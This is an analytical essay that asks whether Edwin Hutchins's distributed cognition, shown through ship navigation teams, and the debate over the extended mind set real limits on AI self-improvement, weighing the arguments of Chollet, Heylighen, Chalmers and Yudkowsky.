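# Does Distributed Cognition Limit What AI Can Do, or Only Change Where Ability Is Measured?

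## Distributed cognition and its charge against classical AI

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies people, their tools and the organisation of their work as one system that remembers, calculates and decides. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, developed it largely from his observations on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s. These observations led him to criticise classical artificial intelligence (AI), the research tradition that explained thinking as the manipulation of symbols inside a single mind or machine. He argued that it had credited individuals with abilities that belong to whole groups and their equipment. This charge now appears in a different dispute, over whether an AI system could make itself far more intelligent in a short time. Some writers infer from it that no single system could. Others accept Hutchins's findings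 but think this conclusion does not follow.

### A position fix on the bridge

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) traces the study to a day in November 1980 when he rode a Navy ship into Seattle. He was aboard to study the steam plant's operators and had gone up to the bridge partly for fresh air. When the project began in earnest in 1984, he still meant to study how individuals think in their ordinary workplaces. He saw how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after a first stretch at sea. The ship in the book is an amphibious helicopter transport he calls the Palau. The names of the ship and crew are pseudonyms, but the conversations come from audio recordings.

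A crew close to land has to know where the ship is, and in those days it found out with paper charts and hand tools. The crew took bearings, which are compass directions from the ship to landmarks. If a lighthouse bears 40 degrees, the ship must lie somewhere on the line that runs through the lighthouse in that direction, called a line of position. As Hutchins explains in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, two such lines cross at a point, which "fixes" the ship. Navigators usually plot a third line to check the work. With perfect bearings, all three lines would meet at a point, but in practice they form a triangle, which is small if the measurements agree and large if there was an error somewhere between the landmark and the chart. Hutchins remarks that the navigator's anxiety is generally in proportion to the size of the triangle.

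The procedure is sensitive to small errors. An error of one degree in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away shifts the line by about 65 metres. If a second line crosses it at a right angle, the crossing point also moves about 65 metres, but if they cross at 20 degrees, it moves about 190 metres. Navigators therefore look for landmarks whose lines will cross at a steep angle, and they have to choose them based on where the ship will be at the next fix.

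On the Palau, entering harbour, this took a team of up to ten people, who usually repeated the whole cycle every three minutes. Charles Bazerman, a scholar of writing who reviewed the book in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), sets out who hands what to whom. With Hutchins's description of the plotting added, the cycle runs like this:

1. On a signal over the intercom, two "pelorus operators", one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already picked. Each looks through an alidade, a sighting device that lines up the landmark with a compass scale, and reads off a number.
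2. The operators speak their numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on the hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and lays it on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed landmark and the base lines up with the chart's directions. He then draws a pencil line near the place where he expects the ship to be.
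5. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water. The team also compares the fix from time to time with radar, satellite readings and dead reckoning, which is an estimate of position from course, speed and time.
6. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and the log, and give orders to the helmsman.

### What the team computes

Nobody in this chain does the whole job. A pelorus operator has to find a landmark, read a scale at the right moment and report the number without talking over anyone. He can do that well without seeing the chart that the plotter works on, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmark. Even the navigator, who understands every step, works mainly from marks that other people made on paper. According to Bazerman, no one person is aware at any moment of everything going on in the process.

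Hutchins calls this process computation, and he means the word seriously. In his account, a computation happens when a representation passes through a series of media. The direction of the lighthouse starts as an angle, then becomes a number on a scale, a spoken number, ink in a log, the setting of a protractor arm, and finally a pencil line. People make each conversion. The ship's position is established only when the lines cross, and it depends on all the earlier conversions and on the surveyors who drew the chart years before. In this sense, the team and its tools compute something that no member computes. The plotter knows the position once the lines are drawn, but neither he nor the operator on the wing of the bridge derived it.

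In a passage that the sociologist Bruno Latour quotes in the same symposium, Hutchins argues that tools such as charts and protractors give the navigator a different problem to solve and do not increase any of his own abilities. Working out where three bearings meet from the numbers alone takes trigonometry. With a chart and a hoey, the navigator lines up edges and draws along them, which people do well. He can then find the ship's position without being any better at trigonometry. A person with a tool can therefore have very different abilities from the same person without it.

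Hutchins also argues that groups must have cognitive properties that depend on how they are organised and that nobody could predict from knowing the members. In one incident in the book, a major mechanical failure left the team without part of its usual information. The sailors had to improvise a new way of dividing up the work, which soon settled into a routine. The same people were doing the calculation, but they had changed who did which part and in what order.

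In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later turned the approach into general principles for studying people and computers. The first is that the unit of analysis, the cognitive system, should include whatever elements work together in a process, whether or not they are inside one person's head. The second is that the mechanisms of thought may include more than the handling of symbols inside individuals. They list three ways a process can be distributed: across the members of a group, between people and material things, and through time. The position fix is distributed in all three ways, the third because the chart preserves work that others finished long ago. Any one part of such a system, whether a person, an instrument, a procedure or an AI model, is a *component*.

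Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired the description of the sailors but doubted the theory laid over it. He argued that the account of what the navigators do would be just as convincing without any talk of cognition and computation. That seems a fair complaint about the vocabulary, but it doesn't challenge the underlying observation. The later argument about AI needs only that observation, which is that the ship's position comes from an arrangement of people and equipment, and knowledge of any one of them would not explain it.

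### The category error

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, stated the classical view that Hutchins attacked precisely in their physical symbol system hypothesis. In their sense, symbols are physical patterns that can combine into larger expressions, and a symbol system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) gives the hypothesis as the claim that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A suitably programmed computer is a symbol system, and if the hypothesis is true, a human mind is one too.

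Hutchins argues that this picture rests on a "fundamental category error". In his view, cognitive scientists looked at what people can do when they work with tools and other people, and wrongly took it for a description of what goes on inside each head. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, his short guide to the book's last chapter, says more bluntly that the field assumed sociocultural systems and the people who take part in them have identical cognitive properties. He adds that this assumption led the field to put symbols in the head as the basic architecture of thought.

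Arithmetic on paper is a simple example of how this could happen. A clerk who multiplies two six-digit numbers with a pencil follows formal rules for moving symbols and gets the right answer nearly every time. A theorist who looks for the explanation only inside the clerk will have to put a reliable store for the digits in there, along with a set of rules and something that applies them to the store. He will in effect have moved the paper into the brain. Hutchins thinks cognitive science did this with thought in general. On Latour's reading, the striking claim of the last chapter is that computers may be good descriptions of sociocultural systems but are bad descriptions of the human mind. Many critics of AI had complained that the computer left out the body and the emotions, but conceded that it captured formal reasoning. Hutchins did not concede even that. In a child's development, he wrote,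 "symbols are in the world first and only later in the head".

Hutchins had another reason to care where people locate an ability. Micronesian navigators cross long stretches of open ocean without charts or instruments and reliably reach very small islands. They use the stars as a compass, judge their heading in the dark from the feel of the swell, and, when out of sight of land, imagine the canoe standing still while the islands move past it. Anyone who believes that technology comes from cognitive ability, and that this ability exists only inside individual minds, would have to conclude that these navigators have primitive minds and the crew on a Navy bridge has advanced ones. Hutchins thought that conclusion plainly wrong, because the two groups have similar brains but different practices and equipment.

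Hutchins (2008), in *The role of cultural practices in the emergence of modern human intelligence*, concludes that we cannot infer an individual's capacities directly from the results that individual achieves. He cites an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen. Infant chimpanzees can match objects that look alike, but even after extensive training they fail to match *relations*, such as pairing two identical cups with two identical shoes. Chimpanzees that had learned from their keepers to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" could do it. Hutchins interprets this as a new ability that came from a new practice, without a change in the kind of brain. The result is suggestive, but the study tested only five chimpanzees, and four were adults, who differed from the infants that failed in age as well as training.

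Latour admired Hutchins's book but noticed that its evidence from the ship also has a gap, because sailors taking a fix apply knowledge that already exists. A defender of the older view could accept Hutchins's whole account of quartermasters and still hold that Galileo, or whoever first worked out the methods behind the charts, did the hard part alone in his head. Latour answered that historians of science had found the same pattern in discovery that Hutchins found in navigation, with communities and instruments doing what legend credits to a genius. He also complained that Hutchins had made almost no use of that research. The gap matters for AI because research on new AI systems is much closer to discovery than to a routine that a crew repeats every three minutes.

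Vera and Simon (1993) defended classical AI in *Situated Action* against a related group of critics, among them Terry Winograd, Lucy Suchman and Jean Lave, who held that researchers can understand human action only in its real setting. The paper came out two years before Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild*, but much of it bears on his argument. Vera and Simon point out that a symbol system takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, often in a constant loop, so the theory had always included the environment. They add that the machines the critics offered as alternatives contain many symbols, and that programs had successfully simulated human thinking on a wide range of tasks over 35 years. Clancey, on the critics' side, replied that situated cognition had never denied that symbolic models are useful. The two sides disagreed about whether such a model is also the mechanism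 that produces the behaviour it describes.

Clancey has the stronger position here, at least against the argument from successful simulation. A program can reproduce the output of a clerk with a pencil whether the digits were in the clerk's head or on the paper, so its success cannot settle where they were. But the same point protects AI as engineering, because a machine that stores the chart, the log and the rules internally may be a poor model of a sailor and still find the ship's position. Hutchins's description of the navigation team as a computational system leaves room for this. Button even complained that Hutchins had kept the computational model of mind and merely extended it to the social world. On that reading, Hutchins objected to where cognitive science had located the computation, which does not prevent engineers from putting it wherever it works.

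### From the bridge to self-improving AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Writers now use *intelligence explosion* to mean accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. *Takeoff* is the broader term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast this would happen, with guesses ranging from weeks to decades.

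Good compares machines with a single person, and the sailors on the Palau give a reason to reconsider that choice. Suppose the ability to design AI systems belongs to laboratories, with their staff, computers, software, experiments and shared literature, as the ability to fix a ship's position belongs to the bridge. Then a machine could surpass every person in a laboratory and still lack the laboratory's ability. The AI researcher François Chollet and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen are among those who argue from such views that self-improvement is limited.

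Hutchins was arguing about how to explain human thinking. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) insists that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition and makes no empirical claims itself, although researchers can frame and test many such claims within it. He applies it to a single brain as readily as to a ship's crew, since a brain also produces its results through the interaction of many parts. If every thinking system is distributed, then being distributed cannot by itself stop a system from improving, and anyone arguing for a limit has to add a claim about how the parts depend on one another. With that claim added, does the charge against classical AI restrict how far or how fast a single AI can improve itself, or does it only change which system's ability forecasters should measure?

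## Explaining an ability, locating it and limiting it

People can use the sentence "the ability belongs to the whole system" either to explain an ability or to claim that it is limited, so they can easily move from the first to the second without noticing. The sentence can mean at least four different things.

### Four claims

The *explanatory claim* is that the organisation of a whole system explains a performance, and no component explains it alone. This is plainly true of the position fix.

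The *change of unit* is the proposal to measure ability on a larger system than the single person or model. It goes beyond the explanatory claim because it needs a further premise about what the measurement is for. A captain about to enter a narrow channel cares how accurate the team's fixes are, but an officer choosing between two sailors for pelorus operator cares how well each of them reads a scale. The officer can agree with everything Hutchins wrote and still test the sailors one at a time. Hollan and colleagues allow for this when they write that the boundaries of the individual are sometimes exactly the right ones, and that for other phenomena they take in too much or too little.

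A *rate limit* bounds how fast capability can grow, and a *level limit* bounds how capable something can ever become. Either can exist without the other. Savings at one per cent interest grow slowly but have no ceiling, while a bottle under an open tap fills quickly and then holds no more.

Neither limit follows from the explanatory claim. An explanation of the position fix describes an existing arrangement. A limit is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed that arrangement, so it depends on how improving one component, with the others unchanged, would affect the performance. We can't infer that effect from the fact that the performance belongs to the whole system, because the explanation of the original performance would be the same whether the effect was large, small or nil.

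### Two improvements on one bridge

On the bridge, improving one component can make the ship's fix proportionally more accurate. In the earlier example, a one-degree error shifts a line of position by about 65 metres when the landmark is two nautical miles away (3,704 metres times the tangent of the error). If a better alidade reduces the pelorus operator's error to half a degree, the shift falls to about 32 metres. The error in the ship's position also falls to about 32 metres, provided the second line is accurate and crosses the first at a right angle, even though nobody else has changed anything.

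Now suppose the plotter improves instead. *Piloting*, a chapter of a US government manual for navigators, recommends taking fixes no more than three minutes apart in restricted waters. It gives 30 seconds as the most a well-trained team should need to measure, record and plot three bearings. Say drawing the lines takes 12 of those seconds, and a new plotter does it in six. The team still takes 20 fixes an hour, because it takes the next bearings only when the navigator calls for them.

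The faster plotter puts the position on the chart six seconds sooner, and in that time a ship at 10 knots moves about 30 metres. But the standard routine already projects the ship's position forward by two intervals, so the navigator has a fair idea of where the ship is. The faster plotter does not increase the number of fixes per hour. The three-minute procedure is a *bottleneck*, a component that does not improve and whose fixed contribution reduces the gain from improving the others.

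According to *Piloting*, the navigator should spend most of the interval interpreting the fix, judging the situation and advising the officer who is steering the ship. The interval also makes it easy to calculate the ship's speed. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, describes a "three minute rule" for this. A ship at 10 knots covers about 1,000 yards in three minutes, so the navigator can divide the distance in yards by 100 to get the speed in knots. Shortening the interval to suit a fast plotter would reduce the navigator's thinking time and make this shortcut unusable.

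The value of a better pelorus operator isn't constant either. Hutchins describes a ship that lost its main gyrocompass, the instrument that gives true directions, while entering a narrow channel. The crew now had to calculate each true bearing by adding four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + magnetic variation + relative bearing

Deviation is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes in its compass, and variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north. The relative bearing is the landmark's direction, measured from the ship's bow. The crew left deviation out of the sum. They tried different versions of the sum for 38 lines of position before they noticed the missing term, and after that they gradually recovered the ability to plot accurate fixes.

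Suppose the missing deviation was three degrees, and the operator's one-degree error was in the same direction. Each line to a landmark two nautical miles away would then be off by four degrees, or about 259 metres. Halving the operator's error would reduce this to 227 metres, an improvement of about an eighth, whereas the same change halved the total error when the compass worked. Including the deviation in the sum again would reduce the error from 259 metres to 65, even if nobody's eyesight or hands improved.

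| Change on the bridge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's error halves, compass sound | 65 m | 32 m |
| Operator's error halves, three-degree deviation left out | 259 m | 227 m |
| Crew restores the missing deviation, operator unchanged | 259 m | 65 m |
| Plotter draws twice as fast, fixes every three minutes | 20 fixes an hour | 20 fixes an hour |

The explanatory claim holds in every row, yet the gain from improving one component ranges from nothing to three quarters of the error.

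Identifying a bottleneck also doesn't establish a limit on growth. The navigator can change the three-minute interval, and *Piloting* tells him to take fixes more often if the water gets shallower than a preset warning depth. If he ordered a fix every minute, the team's 30 seconds of work would leave him 30 seconds to think, and a plotter who saved six seconds would give him a fifth more time. On a merchant ship, where one navigator often takes and plots the bearings himself, he can spend any time saved at the chart looking out of the window. On a ship that relies on an approved electronic chart system, the system fixes the ship's position automatically, and the navigator monitors and cross-checks it.

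A bottleneck slows the whole system's growth only while it improves more slowly than the other parts. It sets a ceiling only if nobody can ever improve it, replace it or find a way round it. If a chart shows a lighthouse 20 metres from its true place, perfect bearings could still give a line 20 metres out. That error is a ceiling for crews using that chart until someone surveys the coast again. To show that a system has a rate limit or a level limit, one has to know facts like these about its particular components.

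### Does the bridge think?

Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether such systems literally think. If they do, "the ability belongs to the whole system" may sound like a deep fact about minds, and it becomes easy to assume that this fact also limits what AI can do.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers started the current debate in 1998 with their defence of the *extended mind*, the view that parts of a person's surroundings can be parts of that person's mind. Under their Parity Principle, something in the world is part of a cognitive process when it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. Otto and Inga both hear about an exhibition and go to the museum, but Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up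 the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that this confuses coupling with constitution. The notebook may be causally connected to Otto's thinking, and he may be lost without it, but it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his thinking. They mock the inference with the example of a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark answers that he never meant the pencil thinks. He claims that an object, like a single neuron, can be part of a larger system that thinks without thinking itself.

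That answer seems right, but it leaves open which larger systems think. Blomberg reports in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that Adams and Aizawa place every process with the "mark of the cognitive" inside the brain. They consider this a contingent fact and allow that thinking outside a brain is possible. They would describe distributed cognition as a theory of "naturally occurring computation". So they accept that the team on the bridge computes the ship's position and deny only that this computing is cognition.

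Robert Rupert offers a simpler alternative, the hypothesis of embedded cognition. He holds that thinking depends very heavily on outside props, often in unexpected ways, but takes place inside the organism. He argues that this explains all the evidence cited by defenders of the extended mind at least as well as their own view does. On Rupert's view, the navigator needs the chart to think as he does, but the chart is a tool he uses and not part of his thinking.

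A ship's navigation team is a harder case than Otto because it has no single brain at its centre, whereas Otto's extended mind, if he has one, is centred on Otto. Proving that Otto's notebook is part of his mind would therefore not prove that a group of sailors and a chart make up a mind. Blomberg looks for an argument that would close this gap and doubts that he has found one. He understands Hutchins to draw the boundary of a cognitive system where the flow of information drops off, so that the parts inside exchange a lot of information with each other and little with anything outside. The bridge fits this criterion poorly. Hutchins treats it as one system, but the telephone line between the sailors on the wings and the chart table carries only the names of landmarks and a few numbers.

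Blomberg concludes that the case for treating the crew as a cognitive system depends on showing that it is some kind of agent, with its own memory, perception and reasoning. Hutchins attributes such capacities to the crew, and even confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But critics can explain what the crew does by what its members do and how they communicate. They can add that the plotter, not the chart, knows where the ship is. Rupert also argues that the spoken numbers and pencil marks are conventional signs, which are not mental representations according to several well-known theories.

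Blomberg tentatively suggests that it would count in favour of a group agent if the system performed computations over representations that play a role in it but that no member understands or uses as such. He does not claim that any ship's crew performs such computations. He also discusses a less demanding proposal by the philosopher Ronald Giere, who treats "cognitive system" as a technical term for anything that produces knowledge. By that definition, the navigation team is a cognitive system because it keeps producing position fixes, although only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know the result.

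### What the two sides agree on

If the pelorus operator gets his better alidade, Clark, Adams and Rupert should all predict that the line will be 32 metres out. If the team gets a faster plotter, they should all predict 20 fixes an hour. They also agree that Otto gets to the museum with his notebook and probably doesn't without it. They disagree about which of the things involved to call parts of a mind.

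A limit on capability is a claim that, whatever improvements people make to certain components, the system will not perform above some level, or will not reach that level before some date. Suppose the two sides of the dispute about the extended mind agree on what each combination of people and tools can do, and on how that would change as the components change. Then any such limit is either true on both views or false on both, so no limit can depend on where one draws the boundary of the mind.

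Where we draw the boundary of a mind can change whether a claim about its limits is true without changing what the person can do. "Otto cannot remember an address until tomorrow" is true if his memory stops at his skull, but false if it includes his notebook. He gets to 53rd Street either way. Anyone who claims that no single mind could do something should therefore specify what equipment the mind has, so that the claim can be tested.

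The argument covers only the dispute over boundaries. Hutchins also makes claims that observation could settle, such as his suggestion, quoted by Blomberg, that navigation requires "internal representation of much less of the environment" than cognitive scientists had expected. If that is right, a machine that copied only what is in a sailor's head would navigate poorly until someone gave it a chart. A limit on capability could in principle rest on facts of this kind. But Rupert can accept Hutchins's suggestion as readily as Clark can, because his own hypothesis predicts heavy dependence on external aids.

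### What the choice of unit does change

The best reply to the invariance argument is that theories affect what people try. Designers work on whatever they think has the ability, and if they are wrong, they may work for years on changes that do nothing or even do harm. A dispute about where thinking happens could therefore affect how fast systems improve, even though it doesn't change what a given system can do.

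Hollan and colleagues give an example from aviation. Older airliners showed the plane's speed on a round dial, which Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker replaced with a digital "tape" in the advanced cockpits of the 1990s. Hutchins observed pilots in flight, interviewed them, studied their manuals and took part in training for two modern airliners. He found that pilots seldom think of the speed as a number. They use the layout of the dial to see how the actual speed compares with the speeds they want. The tape would seem a reasonable modernisation if an airspeed indicator were only for displaying a number, but it had lost the features that made this comparison possible. In the Boeing 737-700, the designers went back to a picture of the old dial on a digital screen.

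Hollan and colleagues blame the lack of any method for finding which features of the dial mattered. That diagnosis is plausible, and the case shows how the unit that designers have in mind guides their choices. But they report no comparison of pilots' performance with the two instruments and describe the copied dial only as "probably better", so it is unclear how much the choice harmed pilots' performance.

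The story of the failed gyrocompass suggests a more serious version of the same mistake. On video, Hutchins saw navigators work with lines of position in five ways. They pictured lines while looking at the chart, drew them in the air with a finger, traced them on the paper, laid the hoey roughly in place without marking anything, and plotted them in pencil. Only the pencil plotting is officially part of the task, so a standard study of the job would probably examine only that.

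Yet the crew found the missing deviation through rough use of the hoey. The plotter had a fix triangle that was far too large. He laid the hoey near one line and nudged it clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller, then did the same with a second line. While setting it for the third, he seems to have realised that this line needed a clockwise nudge too. All three bearings were a little too small, which pointed to a missing term in the sum. Hutchins admits that the step from the three nudges to the missing term could not be observed, so this remains a reconstruction of a single event. If he is right, a designer who thought of plotting as drawing lines might have built a machine that drew them perfectly but took away the tool that helped the crew find the missing term.

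This reply shows that the choice of unit can affect the rate of progress, but it is much weaker as support for a limit. The delay lasts only until somebody looks at the larger system, which doesn't require believing in extended minds. Even Rupert thinks that we can understand a person's thinking properly only if we study how that person exploits the surroundings. Looking at the wider unit can also speed up progress. A navigator who looks only at the plotter will keep asking for faster plotters, but one who counts the three-minute interval as part of the system may shorten it.

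## The argument from distributed cognition to a limit on self-improvement

To get from distributed cognition to a limit on AI, someone has to add a claim about what happens when one component improves and the rest don't. Francis Heylighen added one in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He was responding to David Chalmers, the co-author of the extended mind thesis, who had argued that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, added a similar claim in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Neither of them numbers his steps, but the strongest version of what they share is roughly this:

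1. What a system can do, including how well it can design AI, depends on its body, its tools, the other agents around it and the culture it draws on, as well as on its own processing.
2. A single AI that improves itself changes only its own processing.
3. The body, tools, other agents and culture do not improve at the same pace, and the AI cannot do without them.
4. Therefore each round of self-improvement brings less than the one before, and the process stalls.

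The stall in self-improvement could be a limit on how capable an AI can become, or only on how fast it can improve. Chollet defends both claims, and a good reply to one may not answer the other.

### Dependence on body, tools and culture

Heylighen objects that Chalmers pictures intelligence as a brain in a vat. He thinks intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction between an agent's senses, its movements and the world, so it could not arise in a closed system. Chollet likewise objects to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar". He doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He also cites feral children, who grow up without human company and, he writes, can no longer acquire language when they return to civilisation.

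Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that problem-solving depends on an environment, and knows of no major technical writer on the subject who thinks otherwise. He rejects the step from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows things down a lot". He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body. As for feral children, human infants have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that develops properly without them. We can't tell from these children how much of what they missed an engineer could build in from the start.

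This reply refutes the inference. The octopus and the feral children show that a mind needs surroundings, but not how much it needs. Yudkowsky doesn't establish the amount either. His three days are an illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how much contact with the world an AI would need to design a better AI.

Chollet also argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin flips that goes back to Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule sets the probability that the next flip is heads at

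(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. It adapts to a coin with any bias and does little harm if the coin is fair. It would be useless only if every sequence of flips were equally likely, because then even a thousand heads in a row would give no clue to the next flip. The theorem gives patternless worlds like that the same weight as ours. Since our world has patterns, some methods can work well across a very wide range of real problems, and the theorem puts no practical limit on AI.

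Chollet states a level limit most plainly when he writes that context "puts a hard limit on the maximum potential usefulness of software". He compares software with people, arguing that if the brain were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and end up running the world, which they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a small vocabulary, no writing and few intellectual challenges.

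Yudkowsky's best answer is that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, and someone who compared only chimpanzees might conclude that no primate could. Humans, too, all have brains of the same basic design. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the fact that he didn't take over the world is poor evidence about a machine with both advantages.

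The chimpanzee comparison is very damaging to the hard limit, because humans and chimpanzees share a planet and whatever held chimpanzees back did not hold humans back. But a follower of Hutchins could reply that a lot of the human advantage comes from language, tools and teaching, and point to the chimpanzees that learned to match relations only after their keepers had taught them to use tokens. Also, people with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years before any of them built a rocket. So a better brain can go on to create better surroundings, with no obvious ceiling, but in the one case we know of, this happened extremely slowly. Yudkowsky reasonably asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through the same steps much faster, but his question doesn't refute the rate limit.

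### One component or many

In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers argues that even if intelligence depends on a body and a culture, a self-improving AI need not leave them as they are, because both can be built in. The AI could have a robotic body and live among other intelligent systems, or its designers could simulate the physical and cultural environment along with the brain. Heylighen had suggested that an AI without values would lack a resource it needs, so its progress would slow and level off. Chalmers replies that the only reason Heylighen gives for thinking an AI would lack values is that they require a rich environment, which is no problem for an AI that has one.

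This defeats the premise that a self-improving AI changes only its own processing. If the system can also design better bodies, instruments and colleagues, several components improve together. But these improvements take resources. Chalmers concedes that simulating the surroundings may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. In his rough timetable for copying human intelligence, he allows about two centuries for the brain and then says, "Throw in another century for embodiment and environmental interactions".

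Chalmers can accept the extra century because his timetable is fairly slow. His argument has three stages: AI at the human level, AI above it, and AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He expects human-level AI within centuries, barring something like a catastrophe or a decision not to build it, and each further stage within decades of the one before. Somebody who thinks that bodies, laboratories and institutions would delay each stage by ten years can still accept this timetable, but the same delay would rule out takeoff in a few weeks. Chalmers's reply therefore protects his own conclusion better than it protects the faster versions of the intelligence explosion.

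Yudkowsky challenges the same premise on different grounds. Chollet writes that the usual story equates intelligence with the problem-solving ability of individual agents. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that he doesn't see why the word "individual" matters. He argues that if a computing system pursues goals coherently, the consequences for everyone outside it are the same whether it is one agent or a hundred.

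He's right that a hundred AI agents that improve one another's code, tools and training are as worrying, or as promising, as one agent that does all of it alone. But calling the hundred agents one system doesn't make everything they depend on part of it. If they all wait for chips from the same factory, the factory is still outside the system.

Chollet has a bolder reason for thinking that one AI could not do the job. He writes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, over a very long time and with far more help from books, computers and mathematics than from brains. He then asks whether those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answers, "No, no more than any of us can."

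Yudkowsky spells out the general rule that this answer seems to need: if civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem and reaches a certain point, no single agency can get much further on its own. The rule is false. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion although human players had built up knowledge of the game over centuries, and Yudkowsky adds that AlphaGo Zero later passed human Go players after three days of playing itself. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different from playing a board game. There may well be an explanation, since a chess program can try out a move without leaving the computer, while AI researchers need new hardware and long, costly experiments. But someone would have to establish that separately, because it doesn't follow from the observation that civilisation produced the first AI.

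### Gains that shrink

Heylighen also argues mathematically that self-improvement should fade, because a system that keeps applying the same operation to its own output tends to end up at a *fixed point*, a value that the operation leaves unchanged. For example, starting from 100 and repeatedly taking the square root gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, and so on. These numbers approach 1, which is a fixed point because its square root is also 1.

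His example from software is a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run. A good compiler also makes those instructions more efficient, and since it is a program itself, it can do this to its own code. The first round might double its speed, the second might multiply it by 1.3, and the third by 1.1, making it 2.86 times as fast as it was at the start. If each extra gain continues to be about a third of the previous one, the compiler will never be much more than three times as fast as it was at the start, however many rounds it goes through.

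The arithmetic is right, but it's a result about square roots and compilers. Repeatedly squaring 100 gives 10,000, then 100 million, and the numbers keep growing. Squaring takes in nothing from outside either, so whether a process converges depends on the operation and not only on whether the system is closed. A faster compiler also just makes the same improvements in less time, whereas a better AI researcher presumably thinks of new ones, at least sometimes.

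Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and another of Chalmers's critics, similarly objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude such a series. They require each generation of AI to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount, δ, so *n* generations add at least *n* × δ, which has no upper bound. This reply is logically correct, but the dispute is then about the premise that each generation can build a successor that much better than itself. Anyone impressed by the compiler example will deny that premise, and Chalmers acknowledges that his critics can question it.

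Even if the gains do shrink, there needn't be a ceiling. It depends on how quickly they shrink:

| Each generation multiplies capability by | After four generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.03 and so on | 2.95 | levels off near 3 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on | 5 | rises by the same amount each time, without a ceiling |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on | 16 | doubles each time |

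In the middle row, each generation brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, but capability eventually passes any given level. If each generation takes a year, progress is linear and reaching a level of 101 takes a century. But suppose a more capable AI also works proportionally faster, so that going from 1 to 2 takes a year, from 2 to 3 half a year, and from 3 to 4 a third of a year. Then it reaches 101 in a little over five years. Predicting a stall requires knowing both the size of the gains and how long each one takes, and we can't learn either for AI research from a compiler.

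Heylighen's argument concerns closed systems. An AI that runs experiments, reads new papers and moves to faster chips is not closed, and these outside inputs could keep it from settling at a fixed point. How fast it improves would then depend partly on how fast it can get new results, papers and chips.

### Components that fall behind

Chollet's rate limit is about this supply. He writes that even if one part of a system can improve itself recursively, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". In *François Chollet*, an episode of Lex Fridman's AI Podcast, he describes a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating more. Air friction will hold it to some top speed. Without air, something else will eventually limit its speed, perhaps the speed of light.

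The example is good, but it may help the other side more. Light travels about 300,000 times as fast as the fastest jet aircraft. A device that overcame air resistance but could go no faster than just below the speed of light would have hit a new bottleneck, as Chollet predicts, and would still be far faster than any other aircraft. Yudkowsky notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, yet a fireproof suit won't protect you from one. He calls the underlying mistake "bounded, therefore harmless".

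Chollet's main evidence is the history of science. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to computers and the internet, which help scientists make more discoveries. The number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer on science, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. Chollet says the total significance per period stays flat in physics, biology and medicine.

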